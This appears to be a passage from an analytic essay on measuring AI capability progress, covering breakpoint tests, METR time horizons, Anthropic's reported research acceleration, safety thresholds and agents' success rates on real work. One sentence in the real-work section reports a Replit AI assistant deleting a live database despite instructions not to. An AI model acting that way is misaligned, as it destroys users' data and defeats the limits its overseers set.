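A breakpoint test estimates the date of a change from the data, whereas analysts who pick the date by eye can choose one that suits their argument. The test fits two straight lines that meet at a date τ, so that capability is a + b·t before τ and a + b·τ + c·(t − τ) after it. A program finds the τ that minimizes the total squared error and calculates the ratio c/b. A ratio of 1 means the pace did not change, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled.

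But two lines always fit at least as well as one, and a program that can put the corner anywhere will often put it at a random bump in the data. The ratio therefore means little until we know how often the same procedure finds a corner in data that have none.

Ho and colleagues checked this with simulated data, where they knew the right answer. In their example, 600 models appear over ten years and capability rises at the usual 0.55 units a year. From a chosen date, the rate is two, four or eight times as high. Each model is tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They estimated capability from the scores alone, as they do for real models, and ran the breakpoint test on the frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio passed a set threshold.

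When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the test detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had by far the largest effect on detection time, which was 4.1 times as long on average at four times the baseline noise as at half the baseline. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered.

At the usual pace, capability rises by 0.14 units in three months, so a doubling of pace adds another 0.14. In the example that Ho and colleagues give, the noise in one model's capability is 0.05 units, a little over one ECI point. The extra gain stands out clearly against noise of that size, but it would not if the noise were 0.2 units.

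The test's false-alarm rate is worrying. It reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose a reader believes there is a 10% chance that the pace has recently doubled, and that the test would catch a real doubling 90% of the time (both numbers are invented). At the average false-alarm rate, a positive result raises that chance to only 21%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test, together with other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for a closer look.

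Two to three months is probably too optimistic for real data. In the simulation, about 60 models a year arrive without long gaps, and their scores are available immediately. In practice, developers release their best models in clusters, and some benchmark results take months to appear.

On real scores, the test found a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast and just short of the researchers' threshold of 2. The ratio fell to about 1.7 when they added the sparse data from before 2023. Given the false-alarm rate, this would be weak evidence on its own. But METR's time horizons showed a similar change in 2024, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four, and the faster pace has continued. The two measures are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models.

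The date is also a reason not to rely on impressions. Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the faster trend ironically began in early 2024, when people were saying that pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) was reaching its limits. The usual explanation for the faster trend is reasoning models, but OpenAI didn't release the first of them, o1-preview, until September 2024. Either the fitted date is some months too early or something else had already begun to help.

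### GPT-5 and the "wall" of August 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, many people found it underwhelming, and some concluded that AI progress had stalled. The claim was common enough to prompt rebuttals such as *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*.

Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from what people compared it with. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, wrote that since GPT-4 only o1 and o3 had shocked people, and that o3's results were already far better than expected when OpenAI demonstrated it in December 2024. GPT-5 therefore had to impress people who had seen o3. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, it was 0.14 units better than o3, released less than four months earlier. The usual pace predicts 0.17 units over that time, so GPT-5 was close to the trend. They also found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although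 their data on the oldest models are sparse. GPT-5 was less surprising because several strong models had come out since GPT-4.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a more careful assessment that month in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He calculated that METR's horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Progress in 2025 was thus about 50% faster than the historical rate. He added that the data also fitted a single jump with o3, followed by a return to the old pace.

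He still lowered his expectations, because he had thought much faster progress was plausible. At the start of the year he could imagine an eight-hour horizon by August, but METR's estimate for GPT-5 was only a little over two hours. He cut his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

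A reader objected that OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could serve, in which case GPT-5 would be better evidence of the company's product plans than of the limits of AI. In a comment on the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt soundly treated the release as one data point, replying that most of the change in his view came from the year as a whole and that the release had only prompted him to write it up.

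Later results did not support the idea that progress had hit a wall. As the ECI table shows, capability rose at the same average rate in the ten months after GPT-5 as in the eleven months before it. METR's new test suite raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214, so part of the apparent shortfall had come from the old test. This revision also affects how to judge Greenblatt's forecast. Doubling every 170 days from the old figure gives 4.8 hours in February 2026, just below METR's interval for Opus 4.6, while doubling from the revised figure gives 7.5 hours, which is inside the interval.

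By April 2026 Greenblatt had changed his estimate again. He put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Over sixteen months, his estimate for nearly the same date had gone from 25% to 15% to almost 30%. He called such guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". His reasons for greater optimism also concerned one kind of work, large software tasks whose results are easy to check.

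### A curve that flattens

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani) revived the idea that progress was levelling off by fitting an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models. The curve's inflection point, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each year, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also considered such a curve but placed the inflection far in the future.

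The disagreement comes largely from how the two groups weight errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. GPT-2's horizon is two seconds, so even a tenfold error on it adds almost nothing to the total, while a 20-minute error on GPT-5 adds a great deal, and in effect the models of the last year or so determine the whole curve.

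By that standard the S-curve fits better. Its typical miss is about 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential, based on the mean squared errors that Ge and colleagues report. But METR's interval for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the newest model in the data, ran from 81 to 411 minutes. We can't tell which curve is right from a 13-minute difference in fit when one of the most influential points is that uncertain. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is unfair because the methods minimise different errors, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. They call continued exponential growth plausible and present the plateau as an alternative that deserves equal attention.

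Their simple curve soon failed. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's old estimates for o3 and Grok 4, released shortly before and after the June 2025 inflection point, were 94 and 109 minutes, which implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in their data, and its estimated horizon on the same suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, though with a very wide confidence interval. Opus 4.6 followed at 12 hours. The newer suite gives somewhat longer horizons, but raising the ceiling by 55%, as much as METR raised its estimate for GPT-5, brings it to only about five hours.

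Ge and colleagues also offered a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It treats a system's ability as the quality of the base model multiplied by the reasoning skill that later training adds, each with its own S-curve. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look roughly exponential until the last one starts to level off. On their fit, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless a new breakthrough starts another curve.

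*METR Time Horizons* reached a milder version of this conclusion with a different argument. It predicted that growth would return to one doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of the companies' computing spending and could no longer expand so quickly.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 reply to arguments of this sort, accepts that no process can grow forever. An epidemic, for example, spreads exponentially until it begins to run out of people to infect. But knowing that growth must slow doesn't tell us when it will. We can at least count the people an epidemic hasn't yet infected, whereas nobody has a comparable count for AI. The early part of an S-curve is also almost indistinguishable from an exponential.

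METR's tests of November 2026 found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. These results are evidence against a plateau that began in the middle of the year, at least on tasks with checkable results, but they don't rule out a plateau in 2027. A later version of the paper, for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a more strongly worded title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and its abstract still places the inflection point in the past.

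### How large a change should count?

Regulators and companies may need to decide whether the pace has changed before the statistics are clear. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed rule for when faster progress crosses a safety threshold. A company crosses it if its models improve at least five times as fast as a baseline rate over at least three months. The baseline comes from a fixed past period, because a baseline that rose with every new model could hide a steady acceleration.

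They derived the numbers from what companies had already published. OpenAI's threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is double the normal rate of progress, which they take to mean over a year. Three months at five times the baseline rate yields as much extra progress as a year at twice the baseline.

They then applied the rule to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Mythos scored 161, 16 points more than Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. Over the baseline period, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores rose by 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.7, well short of 5. Measured against Opus 4.6, released 61 days before Mythos, the ratio is 3.3, but that window is too short for the rule.

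If both recent scores were wrong by a point, the ratio would still be between 2.3 and 3.0. The choice of baseline matters much more. Anterola and colleagues would accept either 2024 alone or 2018 to 2024. On Epoch's scale, frontier models in general improved only half as fast before the April 2024 break as after it. If the same was true of Anthropic's models, a baseline from those earlier years alone would raise the ratio to about 5.2, and the same two scores would cross the threshold. A baseline that mixes the two periods would give a ratio somewhere in between.

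The rule also doesn't work as a general test of whether progress has sped up. A company that sustained 2.7 times the baseline for a year would exceed Anthropic's threshold but never reach this rule's threshold. So the fact that Mythos did not cross the rule's threshold is no evidence that the pace was unchanged.

In the spring of 2026, Todd asked whether Mythos showed a change of pace and concluded that it was too early to tell. The model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's index. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, possibly including Anthropic catching up after lagging behind, and an unusually large increase in training computation that the company could not repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model. He could not rule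 out that AI was learning general skills that would make further gains easier, or that it was already speeding up Anthropic's research.

He also named in advance results that would help decide the question, including whether Mythos would reach about six hours on METR's 80% horizon and whether the next one or two major models would also score above the ECI trend. Writing down such tests beforehand prevents an analyst from choosing the starting date or the measure after seeing the results. If the ECI record had kept rising at its rate from before August 2025, it would have reached 162.5 on 9 June 2026, which was the actual record that day. The exact match is partly luck, since scores can shift by a point, but it does not support the idea of a new acceleration across the whole frontier.

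## Evidence from inside the companies that progress has sped up

Public scores up to June 2026 showed no new speed-up across the frontier, but they exclude unreleased models that companies use internally. Anthropic had three such models by October. METR took them into account in its study of the company, published on 5 November, and concluded that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

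Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have stronger protections in place by then, including against theft of its models. In August it wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic invited METR to look into that claim, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Anthropic's statement was therefore correct, but the margin of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate.

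METR's staff worked on the study for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's internal models, records of training compute (the computation used to train models), staff numbers, staff surveys, counts of code and the company's spending on running AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, though some sensitive topics were off limits. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data.

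METR's conclusion combines three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | METR's finding | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rose faster | 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8); about twice in METR's overall judgement (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | The scores of released models |
| AI was the main cause | About 80% of the current speed-up, with great uncertainty | The timing and some remarks from interviews |
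| The speed-up can continue | No major bottleneck in sight for 12 months, with low confidence | Very little until later models appear |

### Scores with and without the unreleased models

The first figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which can include models that no one outside the company has tested. With the baseline of 16.4 points a year that Anterola and colleagues used, a 1.9-fold speed-up means about 31 points a year. METR's baseline is slightly different and runs from March 2024 to October 2025.

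Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and then at 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that its own estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models. The Indian Express gives the codenames of these unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that their training finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October.

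That increase helps answer the best objection to the finding, made by the philosopher Toby Ord. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord argues that, after allowing for a jump at Mythos, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Ord's reading is plausible. At 1.4 times the old pace, Anthropic's models would gain 23 points in a year instead of 31, so his reading implies that about 8 points were a one-off jump. Mythos led Opus 4.5 by 16 points, about 10 more than the old pace would have produced in the time between them, and that excess is large enough to include the jump.

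But after a jump, unlike a change to a steeper slope, later models should improve at the old pace from a higher starting point, so adding them to the data should lower the fitted rate. Adding the models that finished training between July and October raised it from 1.7 to 1.9 instead. This favours METR's reading, although the 0.2 increase is small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Ord's 1.4 also lies inside METR's wider range.

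METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different sets of benchmarks and without certain models. Nearly every version showed a roughly twofold speed-up. These checks make it unlikely that one odd model or test produced the result, but they all rely on scores from the same company.

Mixing released and unreleased models can also create a false speed-up if the analyst dates them differently. Suppose the old models are dated by public release and the new ones by the end of training, three months before they would normally be released. Fifteen months of progress would then appear to take twelve, a speed-up of 1.25 from the dates alone. This kind of error could not produce 1.9 by itself, but anyone who wants to reproduce METR's estimate needs to know which dates were used.

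The case for a speed-up is much weaker when based on public models alone. Mowshowitz accepts METR's conclusion but acknowledges that one could see those models as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. If the pace across all companies had doubled at the start of October 2025, the record on Epoch's index would have reached about 173 by 9 June 2026, more than 10 points above the actual record.

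Epoch AI's April finding of acceleration doesn't confirm METR's either. Epoch compared candidate curves by how well each predicted data left out of the fit, which is a sound way to avoid mistaking noise for a change of trend. But it attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which arrived a year before the change of trend METR found, and it published before Anthropic had trained any of the three unreleased models.

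### Was Anthropic catching up?

A company that starts behind can speed up even if the frontier doesn't. When METR compared Anthropic's models with rivals' models rather than with Anthropic's earlier ones, the company's speed-up looked smaller. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its earlier models may have been less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models were.

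A company that lags can improve faster than the leaders by adopting methods that others have already shown to work, but this extra speed disappears once it catches up. Better tuning to the tests would also raise the AECI, with less benefit to users.

Catching up with rivals could probably explain only part of Anthropic's speed-up. For Anthropic to move at 1.9 times its old pace for a year, its models had to gain about 15 points more than usual. Catching up could account for all of those points only if Anthropic had started a full year behind the frontier (assuming that a point on its index is worth about as much as one on Epoch's). But Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had the longest 50% time horizon METR had recorded, so Anthropic could hardly have been a year behind in software. A five-month lag is more plausible. Closing it would add about 6 points, enough for a speed-up of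 nearly 1.4 times, and leave the other 9 points unexplained.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the objection on public data. 80,000 Hours reports that he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. His conclusion deserves some weight because it went against his expectations, but public data can't show whether the unreleased models were ahead of any models OpenAI and Google had in-house at the time.

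In the opening of its report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR lists several possible sources of error. It may have overestimated the speed-up if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify. It may have underestimated the speed-up because the index has sometimes lagged behind what models achieve in practice. For example, scores on mathematical benchmarks haven't started rising much faster, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

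### Did AI cause the speed-up?

Even a perfect record of scores could not show why they rose. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2.

The employees METR interviewed described AI mainly as an assistant. 80,000 Hours quotes one as saying that some very good leads came only because staff "can spam 10 ideas at Claude" and keep the ones that work. The employees also reported early signs of Claude doing major research on its own in several parts of training, but METR did not count this as the main source of the gain.

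The timing is also consistent with AI contributing to the speed-up, which seems to have begun in October 2025, about when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. However, METR thinks that other causes probably also played a large part in late 2025. If so, the start date is weak evidence of AI's role, and the case depends on why the speed-up lasted. METR argues that a wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started it but could not have sustained it for a year.

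That works against a single event, but less well against inputs that keep growing. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the gain. METR replies that it is confident the speed-up did not come from "an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". Anthropic used more and more computation to train its models, and this surely contributed to their progress. METR claims only that the growth of training compute did not itself get faster, so it can't explain why progress did.

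Suppose, for illustration, that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growing compute and half from research that made better use of it. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, its contribution stays the same, so research's contribution has to triple for total progress to double. A marked acceleration would therefore require a very large increase in research output, which is one reason METR's staff would have found it surprising before they saw the evidence.

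Training compute is only one kind of spending. Anthropic can also hire more researchers, buy more data, run more experiments and pay for more AI agents. METR saw records on most of these, but the public can't see how it weighed them. If Anthropic doubles the computing power its agents use and research speeds up, both AI and the extra spending caused the gain, so METR and the two economists may partly be describing the same thing under different names. It matters whether the speed-up depends on growing spending, because if it does, it will end when the spending stops growing.

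A controlled experiment would give a clearer answer. Anthropic could withhold AI from randomly chosen research projects for a few weeks and compare their progress with the rest. It would be expensive, and a company competing with other labs has little reason to do it.

### The evidence behind the redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate and the analysis of what might slow research down from the public version. METR kept the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

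Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that the benchmark scores, which attract most of the criticism, were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR took the doubling more seriously because of undisclosed evidence. Critics and supporters who discuss only the AECI therefore leave out the main reason for METR's conclusion.

Readers can't check these conclusions for themselves. METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration, so its change of mind is some evidence that the material was persuasive. But METR writes that much of the hidden material allowed several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. It seems reasonable to treat the faster scores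 as likely and the 80% as a well-informed judgement that could be wrong by a lot.

Chan and Huamani reprint a statement of 5 November in which McCandlish wrote that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood in relation to its safety policy. Such an analysis would help outsiders only if it gave dated scores for every model, released or not, and showed how much each input had grown.

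Anthropic answered the policy question within days, in filings for its sale of shares. In an amended prospectus of 2 November, the company had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in a second amendment, on 10 November, that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it had judged that that model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. The declaration adds little to METR's measurements, because it is partly a forecast and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to warn investors early.

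### Will it continue?

A doubled pace of progress that stays doubled is very different from one that keeps increasing. 80,000 Hours describes the second possibility, in which two years of progress fit into one year, then six months, then three. METR said it could not rule out a much faster pace within six months, though it did not predict this continued acceleration.

Whether AI's help with research keeps speeding up progress depends on how much each generation of models raises researchers' productivity and how much more research the next generation takes. Suppose each new generation makes Anthropic's researchers 1.5 times as productive, and the one after it takes 1.3 times as much research to build. The time between generations then shrinks by 13% each time (1.3 / 1.5 = 0.87), and progress keeps accelerating. If the next generation instead takes 1.7 times as much research, the interval grows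 by 13%, and progress slows even though AI is helping more than before. Nobody has published reliable values for either quantity.

METR looked for limits on training compute, compute for experiments, data and new algorithms, and found no sign that any of them would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in the result. This is weaker support than METR has for the other two claims. Failing to find an obstacle in 11 weeks is only mild evidence that there is none, particularly when the people who know most about the obstacles are still discovering them.

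### Staff who feel twelve times as productive

The most dramatic numbers in METR's study came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. In October, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, the average estimate with Claude Mythos 5 was about 6 times.

METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence. People put little effort into them, and one person's productivity is different from the company's speed. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. Ten hours of work would then take about 5.4 hours, so the researcher would be about 1.8 times as fast overall. But if they think mainly of the tasks they hand to Claude, they could sincerely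 answer "12".

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

Their impressions were therefore wrong by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.80). The same error would reduce 12 to 8, which would still be a large gain, so the trial doesn't prove that Anthropic's staff gain little, and it tested tools from early 2025. But it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about the direction of a modest effect, and nobody knows how the error grows when the tools are much better and the work is less familiar.

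In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that newly recruited developers took 4% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. This study had a different problem, because by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they kept some tasks out of the study. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

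This probably pushed the estimate towards zero. Suppose AI halves the time for four of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%, but if developers withhold those four because they most want help with them, the trial finds no saving. METR proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people would follow the rules. We can't conclude from the 4% that AI was nearly useless to programmers in early 2026, or from the Slack polls that it was very useful.

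Surveys can be better than a quick poll, but they are hard to do well. When METR reviewed Anthropic's earlier staff survey in May, it objected to how the questions were framed and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it, a situation much like the one the November study describes.

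### Counting code

Code output can be measured without relying on anyone's memory or mood. Anthropic reported merging 8 times as much code per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. He also notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

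As a simplified example, suppose research output equals the square root of the product of code and other work, so that the two matter equally. If code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, output is multiplied by √8, or about 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, useful code has grown only fourfold and output has doubled.

So the conclusion depends on Kwa's assumption that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as an older one, which there is reason to doubt. When METR (2025) had an AI agent attempt a small set of the real tasks from its developer trial, the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Models have improved since then, and Anthropic's staff presumably review what they merge, but a count of lines can't show whether the reviewers have kept their standards.

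### Other indicators, and what a slowdown would look like

Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work from end to end under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index could also change if those models gave the same work higher or lower ratings.

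Two values are very little to extrapolate from. A straight line from 1% through 26% reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% about a year later. A logistic curve through the same two values reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% in February 2027. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. All these projections assume that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26% was.

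In November OpenAI proposed a very different indicator, how well its base models predict text, and suggested publishing it. A base model is a language model after pretraining, before the later stages that teach it to reason and follow instructions. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, where a piece is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If a model gives three successive pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options each time.

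Perplexity is useful for tracking trends because it changes smoothly, whereas a benchmark task flips from fail to pass. It also doesn't depend on human judgments of the model. But two values are comparable only if the models predicted the same text, split into tokens the same way, and neither model had seen that text in training. Language is never fully predictable, so perplexity can never fall to 1, and gains must shrink as it nears its unknown minimum. It also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, which is where reasoning models made their gains.

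If progress slowed, these indicators would react differently, and some might not react at all.

| Indicator | What would happen if progress slowed | What could hide the slowdown or imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| AECI | New models would gain fewer points per year | Tuning to the tests could hide it; saturated tests could imitate it |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Perhaps nothing, or a levelling-off | Enthusiasm, and growing skill with the same tools |
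| Merged code | It could keep rising | Longer code, or less careful review |
| Share of research that Claude leads | It could rise for months, then level off | Staff hand over more work to a model that has not improved |
| Perplexity | Each new base model would improve on the last by less | Later training could raise capability anyway; closeness to the minimum looks like a slowdown |

The most informative result would be a conflict between two of these measures. If Claude's share of the research rose from a quarter to a half while the AECI returned to its old slope, AI would be doing more of the work without speeding it up. That would be strong evidence against METR's explanation of the past year. If Claude's share and the AECI both kept rising while the growth of spending and staff levelled off, that would be strong evidence against Imas and Garicano's explanation instead.

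## Success rates on real work

None of Anthropic's indicators measures how often AI finishes the tasks people give it. OpenAI has published such success rates for its own researchers, and other groups have tested AI on office work and paid freelance projects. The results are much worse than benchmark scores suggest, although most improved quickly in 2026.

Real work has complications that benchmarks mostly leave out. Lee points out that a workplace task is often tied to other tasks and other people. It may be unclear what needs doing, the goal can change, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did the job well. Much of the necessary context is in people's heads or old messages, where an agent may not find it.

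Mistakes also do more harm outside a test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. On most benchmarks, that would count as one failed task, the same as a formatting error.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch AI does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards the institute expects of people. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard for an employee.

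A score of 65% is the share of the marking scheme that the models satisfied, not the share of jobs they completed. If a report must meet ten requirements to be usable, and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, the agent will score 90% on average but only 35% of its reports will be usable. If it meets each requirement 65% of the time, only about 1% of its reports will be usable. Partial credit is good for tracking improvement, but it is a poor guide to how much work an employer could hand over.

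### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's figures come from the tasks its researchers gave to coding agents in their daily work. For its September series, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each agent had succeeded and to estimate how long the task would have taken a person. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, and its chart omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November update has a longer series and a revised method, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be joined into one line.

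In November, OpenAI reported these estimated success rates for agents working on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

These are large gains in seven months. The condition "on their own" matters because, in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction hasn't worked autonomously, though it can still save a researcher most of a day.

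The averages also hide wide differences between kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) give more of the breakdown than OpenAI's summary.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
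| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (the systems that run finished models) | 25% |

A shift between these kinds of work could change the average even if the models stayed the same. If researchers split their requests equally between monitoring and serving code, the average would be 52%. With four monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, it would be 68%, and with the opposite mix it would be 36%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

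The bias could go either way. Researchers may have learned which requests agents handle well, which would raise the success rate. They may also have started trusting them with harder work, which would lower it and hide some of the improvement. OpenAI's September data showed staff delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. To separate the effects, OpenAI could give a fixed sample of its March requests to the October agents.

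### Naam's 16 minutes

On 21 November, Naam used these data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimated the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI. He put Google's at about 9 minutes, based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. That chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show how fast Google's horizon is changing.

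The two estimates are not a fair comparison between the companies, because Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

He then estimated the newest models' 80% horizons from benchmarks, using the rule that five more points on Epoch's index roughly double the horizon. The estimates are about 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as its real-work figure, and about 6 hours for Google, 41 times as long as its real-work figure.

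Some of this 33-fold gap comes from extrapolating to newer models. The last model on the METR chart that Naam shows, Claude Mythos Preview, has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which is only 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The newer models probably have longer benchmark horizons than Mythos, but nobody has measured them on the same test.

Part of the gap may also arise because the two sources count different people's working time. METR timed skilled outsiders, who can be far slower than people who know the project, and Naam accepts that the difference could be as much as tenfold. If OpenAI's classifier estimated the time an in-house expert would need, its 16 minutes could correspond to 160 minutes on METR's scale. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to 3.3-fold for OpenAI and from 41-fold to about fourfold for Google. At one doubling every four months, OpenAI's gap would close in about seven months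 instead of 20.

This reply is strong only if the classifier estimated times for an expert. OpenAI describes the lengths as the estimated time "a human" would take, which could also mean a competent newcomer. If it does, the gap stays as large as Naam says. Nobody timed people on these tasks, so it would help if OpenAI timed its researchers doing a few dozen of them by hand.

Some of the gap remains even after the most generous correction, so Naam is probably right that a benchmark horizon of several hours does not mean an agent can be trusted with several hours of ordinary research work. His exact multiples are much less certain, because each is an extrapolated figure divided by an estimated one.

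### Two horizons from the same four numbers

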